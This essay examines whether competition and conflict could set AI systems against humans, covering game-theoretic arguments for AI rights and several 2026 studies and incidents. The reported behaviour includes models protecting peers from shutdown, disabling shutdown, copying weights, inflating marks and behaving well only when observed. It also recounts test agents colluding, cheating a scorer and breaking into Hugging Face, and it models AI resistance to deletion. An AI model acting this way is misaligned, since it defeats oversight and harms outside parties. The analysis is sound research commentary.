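*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will gradually produce AI systems that cooperate with each other but not with humans. Companies and armies will copy whichever systems perform best. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to perform better. Hendrycks then examines whether the mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate would also lead AI systems to cooperate with humans.

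- *Reciprocity* makes sense only while humans can benefit AIs. People rarely cooperate with ravens, he points out, because we have no strong reciprocal relationship with them.
- *Kin selection* favours helping relatives. In its standard form, helping spreads if *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related. If help costs 1 and is worth 3, it spreads between exact copies (*r* = 1) but not between an AI and a human (*r* = 0). Hendrycks notes that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.
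- *Group selection* favours groups whose members help each other. A group of AIs that included humans would do worse than one without them, unless the humans contributed something. Selection between groups can also make them vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to neighbouring troops.
- *Moral reasoning* would protect us only if moral truths exist and reason can find them, if they turn out to be good for humans, and if AIs act on them. Even if each of these had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be only 51%.

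Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding applies here, because people still choose which AI systems to copy. Boudry adds that competition can make products safer, as it did in aviation, where an airline that neglects safety loses passengers. Countries competing over AI also have little use for systems that might turn against them.

The aviation example works because an airline's customers are on the plane and bear the risk themselves. The harm from a ruthless AI agent could fall on people who never bought it. For example, a company may well be happy with an AI purchasing agent that bullies small suppliers.

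Hendrycks's argument from kin selection is weaker than his argument from reciprocity. Helping its copies doesn't spread an AI unless it leads to more copies, and people currently decide how many to run. A model that favoured its copies over its users would probably lose customers. That would change if AIs gained control of their own copying.

### A reason to strike first

Humans and AI systems could also come into conflict while they were still fairly evenly matched. Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on this period, in which an AI has a real chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk by trying. They assume that the AI's goals differ somewhat from its owners' goals and that it can anticipate what its owners will do.

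Under present law, an AI is property, so the company that owns it is free to delete it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, which gives the old AI a reason to resist, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot. The company benefits from the replacement, but most of the danger from the AI's resistance falls on everyone else.

Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. Each side has reason to disable the other permanently, because an opponent that recovered could retaliate. In each pair of payoffs, the AI's is listed first.

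| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack even if neither hates the other or feels wronged. Each ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000.

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be deleted might seem more promising. Salib and Goldstein suppose that with this right, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 even if humans exploit its work, and the humans get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting (1,500 against 1,000), and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone (3,500 against 3,000).

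They think this peace would be fragile. If humans became kinder and left the AI to pursue its own goals, the AI would get 5,000 by attacking them and 3,000 by not attacking. The arrangement also depends heavily on the exact payoffs. Suppose a one-sided attack were worth 3,999. To make obedience worthwhile, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they get by ignoring it, so no version of the right would work. Because humans give something up by granting the right, the AI also has reason to suspect that they will withdraw it.

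### What contracts and property would change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights, though they aren't conscious. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. A court could enforce a deal of that size, but not a treaty never to attack each other, because the victim of a successful attack would no longer be able to sue.

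The purpose is to make peace worth more than victory. Suppose trade adds 500 a year to each side's payoff and has a 95% chance of continuing each year. Trade is then worth 500/(1 − 0.95) = 10,000 to each side on average. Peace would give each side 13,000, while attacking a peaceful opponent would give the attacker 5,000.

Property also makes punishment possible, because courts can threaten to fine an AI that has savings. The right to sue would give the AI an alternative to revenge.

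But in this example each side should still attack if it is sure that the other will, because 1,000 is better than 0. Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game with two stable outcomes, one peaceful and one violent. Peace is the better choice for each side as long as it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below 8/9 (about 89%). The two sides can therefore be quite suspicious of each other and still keep the peace, though a false alarm could start a war if it convinced one side that an attack was coming.

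Some researchers think the situation has this form from the start. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the confrontation as a choice between trusting and striking first, and describes both a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one. Which model fits depends on whether a side gains more by attacking a peaceful opponent than by keeping the peace. If war wrecked the power stations and data centres an AI needed, so that winning was worth only 2,500, the AI would prefer peace even without contracts. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and some of their conclusions depend on the payoffs. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

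Their model also treats humanity as one player and AI as another. In reality, a company that wanted to delete an AI might face customers who wanted to keep it, and some AIs might side with humans against other AIs. Such divisions could make an attack less likely to succeed, but they could also make peace harder to keep, since a single reckless company or rogue AI might break it.

The proposal depends most on humans remaining useful. In the example, the AI prefers peace only if trade is worth more than 2,000 in total, or more than 100 a year with a 95% chance of continuing each year. If human work became worth less than that, or if the AI could replace the workers after winning, contracts would no longer protect anyone. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming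 a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) warns that once AI surpasses human abilities, people can no longer enforce an equilibrium.

Rights could even make that day come sooner, because an AI could use its earnings to become more powerful. Humans who foresaw this might strike while they still could. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade makes a strike less attractive, because striking would also destroy the future gains. Their argument is weaker if humans expect their share of those gains to shrink to nothing.

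*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs would have a reason to keep the agreement even then, because the same rules would protect them from each other. If many AIs relied on property law, they might all be reluctant to set a precedent by seizing human property. This is plausible, but they could also agree to respect property among themselves and exclude humans, much as slave-owning societies enforced contracts between the owners.

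The kind of property matters too. *Against Coercion* would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, which would make it hard to shut down lawfully. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that due process and a balancing of rights can reconcile AI rights with safety. For example, a court might let a company switch off a dangerous AI, but not one that had only outcompeted it for a contract. This would work only if the AI trusted the court and people could enforce the ruling.

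### Whether agents already take sides

Current agents can't win a war with humans, but researchers can test whether they favour one another. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment by splitting 64 language-model agents into two arbitrary groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients, where giving one more meant giving the other less. When one recipient came from each group, the agents favoured their own group.

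When Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the bias mostly disappeared. The agents chose options near the middle, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. One would expect the opposite if AI agents naturally saw humans as the enemy.

But the restraint depended on the agents believing that the others were human. The bias could return when they weren't sure. It also returned when the researchers planted a false belief that the others weren't human, either in an agent's profile or in its saved notes. Wang and colleagues think the models learned the group bias from human data, along with a separate norm of consideration for humans that applies only when the models recognise that someone is human. Online, an agent often can't tell whether it is dealing with a person or another program, so it could treat people as outsiders by mistake.

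The experiment concerned points, and an agent that divides them evenly might behave differently if a human were about to delete its partner. Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested a situation closer to this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They gave a model an ordinary job that, done properly, would lead to another AI's shutdown. For example, the model had to mark 20 of the other AI's answers, which the researchers had designed to fail. All eight models tested, which came from several companies, sometimes did things like raising the marks, disabling the shutdown or copying the other AI's weights to another server.

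The computer scientist Dawn Song, who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the prompts didn't mention protecting anyone. The models did learn about their past relationship with the other AI from files or notes.

Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* doubt that this was loyalty. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai pointed out that the models learn from human data and that people tend to protect one another. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought it more likely that "models are just doing weird things". The models may also have detected they were being tested. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" describes the outcome and that the team never claimed the models had a real motive to protect their peers.

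If the models were loyal to AI in particular, they should have protected a human less than another AI. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, which replicated the experiment with five of the models, tested this on four of them by replacing the other AI with an employee who would be fired for a low score. The models protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI, and the difference was not significant. This is good evidence against a special loyalty to other AIs. It is less informative about what the models would do if they had to choose between saving an AI and saving a person, because none of them faced that choice in this comparison.

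The replication also found that models did more for partners with a good record of cooperation, which looks like reciprocity. But they still tended to favour even partners with a bad record. An agent that held a grudge could easily have acted on it by giving such a partner the mark it deserved.

Among five versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the protection generally declined as the models got larger, though not steadily. In a small model called OLMo, further training changed the form of misconduct more than its total rate. The total across four kinds of misconduct was 16.3 at an early stage and 15.1 at the end, but copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. If larger models behave the same way, developers could train away the obvious misconduct and be left with misconduct that is harder to see.

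### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, worked together through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat.

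According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face had done nothing to provoke revenge, and the agents treated it as a possible source of that information.

The agents cooperated on a large scale but left out the people they affected. A shared goal and too little regard for whoever was in the way were enough, without any hostility to humans as a group. The agents also had an unusually direct reason to work together, because a trick one of them used to fool the scorer could help the others too. Agents with competing goals might not have shared what they found.

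The agents' motive is uncertain because investigators had to infer it partly from the agents' own records, and noze notes that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Not every agent went along with the others. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes one that judged another agent's activity malicious and decided not to take part.

### Whether people could start a cycle of retaliation

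In experiments with more than 6,000 people, reported in October 2026, participants paid to punish unfair algorithms about as often as they paid to punish unfair people. Some may have wanted to punish whoever built the algorithm, and others may have reacted out of habit.

For this to become a cycle, the AI would have to answer the punishment with further harm. The cycle would then grow or die out depending on whether each response did more or less damage than the one before. If each does 80% as much, an initial harm of 10 leads to a total of 50. If each does 120% as much, the tenth response is about six times as bad as the original harm. People tend to feel that their own retaliation is fair, so both sides could believe they were merely getting even while the damage increased.

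At present, the AI's side of the cycle is mostly missing. An algorithm that sets prices or screens job applications doesn't register that a customer has punished it, and its owner bears the loss. Language-model agents can detect bad treatment, but they differ widely in how they respond, as the apology experiment showed, and they don't retain the offence unless someone saves a record of it.

A company's training could keep a cycle of mistrust going even if the AI felt no resentment, with each step looking like a sensible response to the one before. Suppose customers who feel cheated by a refund agent make false claims to get even. The company then trains the agent to be more suspicious, so it refuses more honest claims and more customers feel cheated.

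Shutdown could lead to a more dangerous cycle. Engineers may regard switching off a faulty AI as maintenance, but it would prevent an AI with goals of its own from pursuing them. If the AI resisted, people would have a stronger reason to shut it down, and Salib and Goldstein expect governments to help them. The AI would then have more reason to resist. If other AIs had learned to protect it, as the models in the Berkeley experiment protected their peers, a dispute over one faulty system could draw in systems that nobody had planned to switch off.
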